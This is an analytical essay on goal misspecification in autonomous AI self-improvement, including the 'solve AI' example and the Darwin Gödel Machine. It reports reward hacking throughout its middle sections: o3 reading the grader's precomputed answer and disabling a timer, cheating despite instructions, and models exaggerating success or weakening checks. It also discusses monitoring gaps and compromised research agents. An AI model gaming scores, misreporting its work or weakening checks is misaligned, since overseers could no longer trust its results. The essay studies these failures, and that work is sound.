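# Goal misspecification in autonomous AI self-improvement: why "solve AI" does not capture human needs

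## The self-improvement loop and where its goal comes from

An AI system improves itself when it helps produce its next version, for instance by writing some of the data that the next version trains on or by rewriting the code around it. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each design could lead to a better one. Parts of self-improvement are now routine. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that revise their own answers, train on their own output or carry out AI research.

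Every self-improving system needs a standard for what counts as better. Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the goal or standard people give a system and what they want from it, including what they have not written down. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, warn in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that a fully autonomous self-improving system can have this problem, for example if "what it means to 'solve AI' does not take human needs into account".

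Weston and Foerster offer no argument for this. The example is a parenthetical remark in a position paper that mainly recommends co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do AI research together and each makes the other better at it. The paper does not explain how a system would come to pursue a goal that leaves people out, or why better wording would not fix the problem. The claim may well be right, but assessing it has to start from how self-improvement works, and in particular where goals enter the process.

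### One round of the loop

In each cycle of a self-improvement loop, an AI system proposes a change to itself or its successor, an evaluator judges the change, and the loop keeps or drops it. Two choices come before these three steps, so a full round has five. For example, a laboratory might want a model that is more useful to programmers.

Someone first has to choose a problem. The laboratory might pick the model's tendency to break old features while adding new ones, and leave its poor explanations for later. This is the most obvious place where a goal enters the loop, because the loop can address a problem nobody picked only by accident. Chen and colleagues treat this choice as separate from the rest of the work. Better checking can show whether an attempt succeeded, but not what was worth checking.

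The next part of the loop is the score, the measurable quantity used to judge whether one version is better than another. The laboratory might use the share of programming tasks on which the model's code passes automatic tests. It could instead ask experienced programmers for ratings, or subtract points for slow code, and each choice would favour different models. Chen and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of self-improvement, where "better" means better according to some evaluator. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a test suite, a trained model or a human rater.

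The third step, proposing a change, can introduce a preference that nobody stated. If the model writes ten thousand practice problems for its successor, it writes the kind that its own training disposed it to write, and the loop can only select among proposed changes.

The evaluator then runs, and the score that counts is the one someone implemented, with its particular tests, time limit and any bugs in the test suite. If a trained model does the judging, its biases also affect the score.

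Last, a person or a program has to decide whether to keep the change. Suppose the new version passes 3% more tests but writes code that people find harder to read. A rule based only on the score would keep it, while a rule that lets a person object might not. Either rule determines how much readability the laboratory will give up for a higher score. Whichever version is kept becomes the starting point for the next round and often generates that round's proposals.

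How much a round of self-improvement can change depends on what the system is allowed to modify. Weston and Foerster list five things: the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data, the objective (the quantity that training increases), the architecture (how the network is structured) and the overall code. Their classification of methods, slightly shortened, is below.

| Method | Weights | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Code |
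|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Training on the system's own answers or actions | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Training on tasks that the system sets itself | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-evaluation and self-reward | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rewriting its own algorithm or architecture | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Full recursive self-improvement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

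The objective column matters most for the question of goals. Where the entry is "no", people write the objective and the system works towards it. Even then, the system may raise its score without achieving what people wanted the score to measure. Weston and Foerster list this problem, called reward hacking, among the open problems of training on a system's own answers.

Where the column reads "yes", the system also helps set the objective. One of their examples is Constitutional AI, a method in which a model produces feedback that is used as a training signal. The open problems there are whether such judgments are reliable and fit human values. They describe full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs successively more capable versions of itself, as still theoretical. Chen and colleagues similarly draw their main distinction between systems that improve against a fixed external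 evaluator and systems that also change the criteria of improvement.

### Who checks the changes

Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews each change, as programmers do with code an AI assistant suggests. In the second, which they call human-on-the-loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite judges each change, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements, and no person reviews them. This is an autonomous loop, the kind Weston and Foerster warn about. In a human-guided loop, people keep helping to choose the problems, the scores or the changes that survive.

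Nearly all the research in the survey falls in the middle. Chen and colleagues found few closed loops of any kind, and they regard systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without anyone reviewing the result as the most consequential kind. They also concede that they can see only what the leading laboratories publish about their practice, so the survey probably misses some of the most advanced work.

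They also state another limitation that bears more directly on goals. Their scale records who validates an improvement against the current criterion, but not whether that criterion is still the right one. A person can review every change and approve each one because it raises the score, even if the score is a bad measure throughout. An autonomous loop starts with a human goal, because people wrote its first instruction or score, but it has no one who, forty rounds later, compares the result with what those people wanted and notices a difference.

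### Misspecification and other failures

Other things can go wrong in a loop besides misspecification, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different repairs.

A misspecification lies in the goal or the score itself. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an AI agent on a small set of real-world software tasks. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. The tests covered only part of what the reviewers wanted, so a loop that kept whatever passed the tests would have kept a lot of code that the reviewers rejected. Lack of skill may explain some of the shortfall, since the result does not show whether the agent could have satisfied the reviewers if its score had depended on their approval.

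Goal misgeneralisation is harder to see from outside, because the system learns a different goal even though the score is right. In the usual example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward described what the researchers wanted, but nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "get to the end". More varied levels would have helped, but rewriting the score would not have.

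In misuse, the wrong person supplies the goal, rather than the right person making a mistake about it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, points out that AI research agents inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence the development of later systems, though the paper describes this as a risk and does not report an incident. The agent would be faithfully serving the attacker's goal, so the remedy is security.

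That leaves plain incompetence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the scientists who submitted the papers grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They persisted with approaches that were obviously not working and made little use of feedback. The agents had the right questions, and more capable agents might have answered them, but greater capability does not by itself correct a wrong score.

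Weston and Foerster's example belongs with misspecification, because a system could be competent, secure against intruders and entirely faithful to an instruction to "solve AI" and still leave people out. The categories mix in a running loop, since a version that learned the wrong goal in one round may write the proposals, or even the score, for the next.

### How much of AI research machines do

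No company had disclosed a fully autonomous loop for building its next model by November 2026, but AI systems were doing a large part of the work. The most specific figures come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which published an index of its own research and development in September. The index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5.

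These figures are Claude's ratings of its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how the work was done, and had a separate Claude evaluator assign the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A lenient evaluator would probably distort the 26% figure more than the trend, so the jump since February likely reflects a real change even if 26% is too high.

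It is less clear what human supervision amounts to at this scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it runs. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Researchers also supervise their own agents. But the monitors check for dangerous behaviour, so a change that is safe to run but improves the wrong thing would not trigger them.

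Reviewing each change has become harder too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. This puts pressure on a laboratory to move from checking every change towards auditing results. Anthropic's account also gives a small example of a metric that doesn't match what it is meant to measure. Its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

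OpenAI reports a similar division of labour. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop or deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In OpenAI's data, agents increasingly contributed at many stages of research between January and August, but still rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

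Sarma and colleagues wrote in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems matters because they also find that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, according to quotations in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staff told METR that the gain came primarily from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. The Indian Express'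 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than a doubling of the overall pace, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports.

The estimate is imprecise. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned" by Anthropic, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development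 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR went a little further in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

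The doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", and Lorica adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Laboratories can most easily write a score for such tasks, so METR's figure is least informative about work in which the score is most likely to diverge from the intended goal.

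## What "solve AI" leaves undecided

"Solve AI" is a very poorly specified instruction. Weston and Foerster use the phrase in more than one sense. In one passage, solving AI means "a positive solution for humanity", which they take to be AI that helps people in every area of society without taking decisions away from them. Elsewhere they write of solving AI's capability and safety problems, and remark that solving AI involves much more than coding. They also hope for systems so good at machine-learning theory that people could have provably safe AI. Researchers often use the phrase this loosely, and it rarely matters in conversation, but it matters in a self-improvement loop because the best version of a system under one sense will sometimes not be the best under another.

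### Vague, incomplete and wrong goals

Suppose a couple hire a builder and tell him to make their house better. That goal is vague because it has at least two readings that would sometimes favour opposite choices, and it doesn't specify which one to use. The builder might brick up a window if he takes "better" to mean warmer, but enlarge the same window if he takes it to mean brighter.

If the couple ask the builder to halve their heating bill, the goal has only one reading but is incomplete, because it covers one thing they want and leaves out others, such as fresh air. A builder who seals every gap may leave them with mould. They could fix the goal by also asking for adequate ventilation.

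A wrong goal also has a single reading, but it aims at something people do not want, or want only because it usually comes with something else. The couple would give the builder a wrong goal if they asked for a house that an estate agent would value as highly as possible, while planning to live in it for the rest of their lives. Adding conditions would not turn this into their actual goal, so they would need to replace it. The boundary between wrong and incomplete goals is blurry, since a goal that leaves out enough can end up aiming at something different.

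A builder can start work on a vague instruction because he can ask the clients about details later. The evaluator in a self-improvement loop needs a definite way to rank versions before it can compare any two of them, so someone has to choose an interpretation of the goal first. The goal is then no longer vague, but it is incomplete if the interpretation covers only part of what people wanted, and wrong if it covers something else. The interpretation could match exactly what people wanted, but for a goal as broad as "solve AI" that would take extraordinary luck. The choice may be deliberate, or a programmer may just use the test suite that is already installed. In an autonomous loop, the system may make the choice itself.

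Anyone can tell that "solve AI" needs explaining. Replacing it with "raise the average score on these forty tests" also removes that useful warning, because the new goal looks like a finished specification.

Adding conditions one at a time is a slow way to specify a goal fully. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome its user defines overwhelmingly likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user defines the outcome by her distance from the building's centre. An explosion that throws her body clear would satisfy the definition. Yudkowsky then adds a regret button, and the device avoids any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button, and that future scores very well because the button was never pressed. The story exaggerates how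 badly an ordinary system would do, because the Outcome Pump has unlimited power to search for odd solutions, but it shows that an incomplete goal gives no weight to anything it leaves out.

### Five readings of "solve AI"

A laboratory's evaluation team might take "solve AI" to mean that one system holds the best score on every benchmark in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Researchers write harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy, so a team that reached this goal might have to reach it again the following year. This reading also leaves out any need that nobody has written a test for, such as the need for advice that helps the person who takes it.

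Topping every benchmark does not even guarantee skill. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous. It reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The audit classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution rather than working one out. People want high benchmark scores mainly as a sign of something else, so topping every benchmark is a wrong goal rather than an incomplete one.

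OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. On that basis, someone could say that AI is solved when it matches people at all paid work, so that no employer could get better results from a person for the same money. This goal leaves out the wages most adults need for food and rent, and the bargaining power workers have, to some extent, because employers need them. It also excludes unpaid work, such as raising a child, but includes any work someone will pay for, so matching the best designers of addictive slot machines would count as progress.

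Weston and Foerster reject this reading because they want AI to augment people rather than automate everything they do. This disagreement would affect which versions of an AI a self-improvement loop keeps. Suppose version A does a bookkeeper's job alone, and version B doubles the bookkeeper's speed but cannot work without her. A laboratory that wants AI to match people at paid work would keep A, and Weston and Foerster would presumably keep B.

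For a company that builds AI models, it may be more natural to read "solve AI" as automating AI research. At the end point of Anthropic's scale of automation, the system does all of the research by itself. But that doesn't settle what the research is for. "Better AI" will probably come to mean whatever is easiest to measure, and needs that are harder to measure could lose out. Capability research has firm measures of success, such as how fast a program runs, while research on aligning AI with human values has weaker ones. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that systems which cheat on their scores might therefore hold back automated safety research while automated capability research continues.

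Building a provably safe system would address the human need for protection from harm, but only in part. Researchers would be finished when they had proved that the system satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions, and someone still has to choose the property. The proof would not cover any harm that nobody wrote down as a property. For example, a proof that a model can never send data out of its own computer would not cover bad medical advice that appears on the screen. The goal also leaves out every benefit of AI. A system that never did anything would satisfy many safety properties, so usefulness has to be a separate requirement.

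"Solve AI" could also mean making AI that leaves people better off. This reading comes closest to Weston and Foerster's positive solution for humanity and does not explicitly exclude any need, but it makes it much harder to say when the work is finished. Income, years of healthy life and satisfaction reported in surveys are all reasonable measures, over five years or fifty, and they can move in different directions. A system could also raise incomes while making people lonelier. Because this reading is vague, a laboratory that used it as the goal of a self-improvement loop would still have to choose what "better off" means.

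A laboratory might try to avoid choosing among the five readings by pursuing them all at once. It would then need to decide how much safety to give up for a given gain in speed, or how many jobs for a given gain in income. Those tradeoffs, which the five readings do not specify, would determine its real goal.

### Needs, preferences and interests

Weston and Foerster do not define "human needs" either, and the term covers at least three things that come apart.

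A need is something whose absence harms a person whatever else they are trying to do, such as food, safety, company or some control over their own life. A preference is what a person would choose, or says they want, at a particular time and given what they know. Something is in a person's interest if it makes their life go better, whether or not they want it or know about it. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure needs treatment and has an interest in getting it, but has no preference about it. A student who asks a model to write her essay has a clear preference, but writing it herself may well be in her interest.

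Philosophers disagree about how separate preferences, interests and needs are. On some views, a person's interests are what they would prefer if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. But the difference that matters to a laboratory is in the evidence for each. Preferences show up in ratings, clicks and purchases. A need that someone has not noticed, or cannot pay to meet, hardly shows up in the data an AI company collects. So a laboratory that sincerely tries to serve people's needs will probably end up serving preferences, mostly those of its own customers.

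A developer can also make the opposite mistake and override what people ask for in the name of their interests. The developer is then deciding how other people should live, and may be wrong. "Solve AI in a way that takes human needs into account" is therefore still a vague goal, even when people's needs don't conflict. But it is better than "solve AI" because it rules out some readings, including the one about benchmarks.

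### The purpose put into the machine

The concern is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also described a learning machine that prepares for war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game do not match what people actually want for their country, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but leads to the country's destruction.

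The factory's goal is incomplete because the owner wants bottles, but only as many as he can sell. The war machine's goal is closer to wrong than incomplete, because nobody wants points.

People often quote Wiener's conclusion without its condition. He wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If the owner can correct a machine every week, a poor goal is usually only a nuisance. Wiener thought that correction could fail because machines act faster than people, or because people lack information. He compared the lack of information to ataxia, a condition in which a person's muscles work but the person falls over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. The factory owner could have switched off the machines on any day of those six months,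 but he had no news about sales.

Wiener's evidence was that programs had learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat their programmers. This supports his claim that machines can find strategies their designers did not foresee. For the claim about purposes, he relied on thought experiments and fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice, which show how a literal-minded helper could go wrong but not how often one would. Most factory owners also notice when bottles stop selling, because they have accountants, sales staff and customers who cancel orders.

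The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took up this point about surroundings in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, writing out what they do foresee costs money, and a court could not verify some of what they care about. Contracts work anyway because institutions outside the document fill the gaps. A court can add a term that both parties would have taken for granted, and custom and the wish to keep a customer fill many of the remaining gaps.

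Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not cover vases. A human worker with the same written instructions would walk around it. Her contract does not cover vases either, but she knows that employers don't want their property smashed and that she would get in trouble for it.

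When a contract does not cover something, people treat the matter as open and look elsewhere for an answer, whereas a machine gives zero weight to anything its objective omits. The analogy between contracts and objectives is limited, since courts act after the damage is done and depend on people having something to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore recommended research on AI that could fill gaps as people do, by learning a community's norms and what they imply in a new case. They wrote before language models had learned a good deal about human customs from text.

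### Would a capable system understand what people meant?

This leads to the most common objection to the whole worry. A system clever enough to redesign itself, the objection goes, would be clever enough to see that nobody who said "solve AI" wanted to leave people worse off. The argument needs three premises:

1. A system that can improve itself can also work out what people meant by their instruction.
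2. Having worked that out, the system will act on it.
3. There is something definite that people meant.

Most of the published debate concerns the first two. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, answered an early version of the objection in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He granted that a superintelligent system would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they did. But it would act on the objective they had written into the much simpler "seed" program from which it grew, before it understood anything. Their mistakes about human values would keep driving its behaviour even after it understood those values very well. Nor could they instruct the seed to adopt the right values once it was clever enough, because they would have to give it a criterion for recognising those values, and that criterion would contain their mistakes.

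Bensinger was describing a self-improvement loop that starts with a bad goal. The system that would start such a loop has changed since 2013. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made part of the problem easier than MIRI's writers expected. He wrote that an instruction can fail because it does not capture what its author wants, or because its recipient is not disposed to follow it. On his reading, MIRI had expected both problems to be hard to solve for AI. He pointed to a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called it a fairly realistic picture of AI, because the broom's objective left out other things its master cared about.

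Barnett replied that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally does what a user intends and gives sensible answers to ethical questions. Developers can therefore ask a model whether an outcome is good and get a judgment not much worse than an average person's. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the problem was fully solved. A laboratory could still use such a model in a self-improvement loop, for example by asking it before each change whether people would approve.

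Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes matters because designers have to get all of it into what the system prefers, which is a different and harder task than getting it into what the system can predict. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, similarly argued that any capable AI could read Wikipedia, watch some people and work out what they value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language understanding would help people handle a superintelligence. When one commenter proposed making systems reason in readable text so that people could check it, Bensinger asked whether that really solved a major part of the problem.

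Others in the discussion argued about how much a built-in judge of human values is worth. One wrote that a few lines of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but that nobody would call this progress. Another replied that a stranger lacks context and thinks more slowly than the system, while a language model inside the system need not have either limitation. I think a third commenter made the strongest point on MIRI's side.

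A better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so the intended goal has to become easier to specify relative to the others.

The first premise still holds up well, and Barnett deserves some credit for insisting on it. He quotes someone on the MIRI side conceding that they had not expected such good language ability so early. The timing matters because people can now use a model's understanding when they set the goal, which Bensinger's programmers could not do. A system that reads "solve AI" today is unlikely to interpret it in a way that everyone would find absurd.

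### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The second premise raises an old philosophical question about whether beliefs alone can motivate action. Under the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, they cannot motivate anyone without a desire. A system could then believe that its makers wanted people to flourish without being motivated to act on that belief. If Hume was wrong, some beliefs might motivate by themselves, and a system that understood human needs might come to serve them. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that Bostrom avoids relying on Hume. He argues that a strong enough final goal would override any motivation such beliefs produced. He also argues that a system could be intelligent, in his sense of being good at achieving its goals, without forming such beliefs.

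What trained models do is an empirical question, and some participants in the 2023 discussion objected to MIRI's confidence about it. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Vojta Kovarik, taking a middle position, wrote that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly. Those systems would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep them under much stronger pressure to score well.

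There is now a fair amount of evidence on that last condition. In 2025 METR found that recent models often cheated on its tasks. For instance, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that timed the program. METR then asked o3 10 times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

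METR also tried telling the model what it wanted. It added different sentences to the prompt for one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
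| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that clearer instructions did not come close to solving the problem. With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which is too few to tell whether any of the sentences helped or hurt.

The result needs several qualifications, most of which METR makes itself. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. It may have treated the tasks as a game in which clever tricks are fair, and the Alzheimer's story was probably too contrived to convince it otherwise. The model's answer afterwards also doesn't prove that the same judgment played any part when it wrote the code. Cheating was also rare on most of METR's tasks. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the general software tasks, but in about 30% on a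 set of AI research tasks, which are the kind of work a self-improving system does. METR suggests the rate may have been higher there because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a separate check with four scenarios, one of which adapted METR's research tasks. Again o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Claude model working from a single prompt judged these tests, so the comparison between companies deserves some caution.

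Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one set of tasks in February and March 2026. He also cites an analysis of real coding sessions by Transluce, a research organisation, which found high rates of models exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. If understanding were enough to prevent cheating, more capable models ought to cheat less, but the studies Rogero collects disagree about whether they do. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. Results from a test called ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except for Claude models, while those from another called SpecBench showed the opposite.

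The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which Rogero also describes. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on different assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested which the model followed when these conflicted. It strongly favoured what the grading program rewarded, and increasingly so as training progressed. One simple explanation is that training rewards whatever satisfies the grader, so understanding the user earns nothing extra when the user wants something different. Another is that models reason their way into treating a shortcut as legitimate. Rogero quotes a benchmark study in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, and its author thought that models often framed their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

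Even so, GPT-4 did what its users intended most of the time, as Barnett observed, and o3 completed more than 99% of its runs on METR's general software tasks without any cheating that METR detected. Models can also ask what people want. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested coding agents on instructions with important details missing. When the agents could question a simulated user, they got useful information and did considerably better. But they had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, and a system would need to make that distinction before it thought to ask what "solve AI" means.

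Putting the understanding into the goal would not guarantee the second premise either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes a badly specified objective from a failure to learn the objective, and divides that failure into three errors. The kind of model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and training stops before it has found the best settings available. None of these errors can be negative, so a model satisfies its objective perfectly only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. This argument is sound but does not establish how large the errors are, since even a model that misjudged one request in a million would count as a failure. The sampling error is probably the most serious for human needs, because it can lead to goal misgeneralisation, as it did with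 the CoinRun agent.

### Whether there is an intention to find

The third premise gets less attention, and for "solve AI" it may be the weakest of the three. Someone who shouts for help getting their mother out of a burning building has a definite wish that any listener understands. The people who start a self-improvement loop may have no comparable wish about the bookkeeper. If an interviewer asked a laboratory's staff whether a finished AI should replace her or assist her, they would disagree. Many would say that it depends, and might answer differently after hearing what bookkeepers think. A system with a perfect model of their minds would find only these conflicting and tentative answers.

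Barnett's standard, the judgment of an average person, works well for flooded rooms and burning buildings, where nearly everyone agrees. It gives much less guidance on how far AI should take over paid work. Yudkowsky once proposed a more ambitious standard called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Barnett regards it as an aspiration for an ideal world rather than a requirement for avoiding disaster. Applying it would also require choices about what people learn first and whom they talk to, since these might change their conclusions.

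So a system could fully satisfy the first two premises, understanding its makers and aiming only to do what they intended, and still have to answer questions they never settled. It could ask them, and they might then decide, but in an autonomous loop it would probably pick an answer and carry on.

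## How a broad goal becomes a score

A self-improvement loop needs a definite way to rank versions, and "better AI" doesn't provide one. The usual solution is to score each version and prefer the one with the higher score. A laboratory could instead have a judge pick the better of two versions, but someone would still have to choose or train the judge.

Even a very rigorous design for a self-improving system needs a score. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), "helps" means that the rewrite increases expected utility, so someone has to define utility mathematically before the machine can prove anything about it. The proof wouldn't make that definition a good one, and the same is true of a proof that a system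 is safe.

### A system that rewrites its own code

Most changes to a real AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests. The system improves a coding agent by changing only the code around a fixed language model, such as the agent's instructions, tools and working routines.

The experiment starts with one simple agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor, because a weak agent may contain a feature that proves useful later. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. But agents with higher scores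 are more likely to become parents, so the score strongly influences which features spread.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the system solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. For example, the system learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to write several solutions and choose the best. On SWE-bench, the best agent performed about as well as the best independently checked open-source agent designed by people.

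### What each translation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues hope that automating AI research will bring the benefits of AI sooner. They needed three steps to turn "better AI" into something a computer can measure, each reasonable on its own.

The goal of "better AI" became "better at improving itself". This is attractive because a system that is good at improving itself could later improve in whatever way people care about, but the new goal doesn't include any of those ways. Under this goal, the better version in the earlier bookkeeper example would be whichever one was better at producing its own successor, regardless of whether it helped the bookkeeper or replaced her.

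The goal "better at improving itself" then became "better at coding". Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption and defend it on the grounds that an agent modifies itself by editing code. Sakana AI's own account of the work, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, states more directly that a higher coding score means the agent "has also gotten better at improving itself". But measuring coding ability leaves out the judgment needed to decide which changes are worth making, since a very good programmer can implement a bad idea flawlessly.

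Some evidence supports the assumption. In a control experiment, the original agent wrote all the modifications, however good the later agents became. Progress slowed early, which suggests that agents with better coding scores also wrote better improvements. But the researchers measured those improvements by coding scores too, so the experiment can't show whether the agents became better at improving anything else. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is meant to measure the capacity for self-improvement more directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its metric applies to a family line of agents instead of a single agent. Each agent in the line still needs its own score.

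Finally, "better at coding" became "passes these tests". This leaves out whatever the tests don't check, such as whether a colleague could understand the code or whether the programmer should have asked the client a question first. METR's reviewers rejected most of the code that passed such tests.

The tests also covered only a sample of each benchmark, because running every agent on every task would have cost too much. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points, nearly a third smaller. Some of the difference is probably luck, because one task in 50 is worth two points, and choosing the highest scorer among many agents tends to favour one that was lucky on those tasks.

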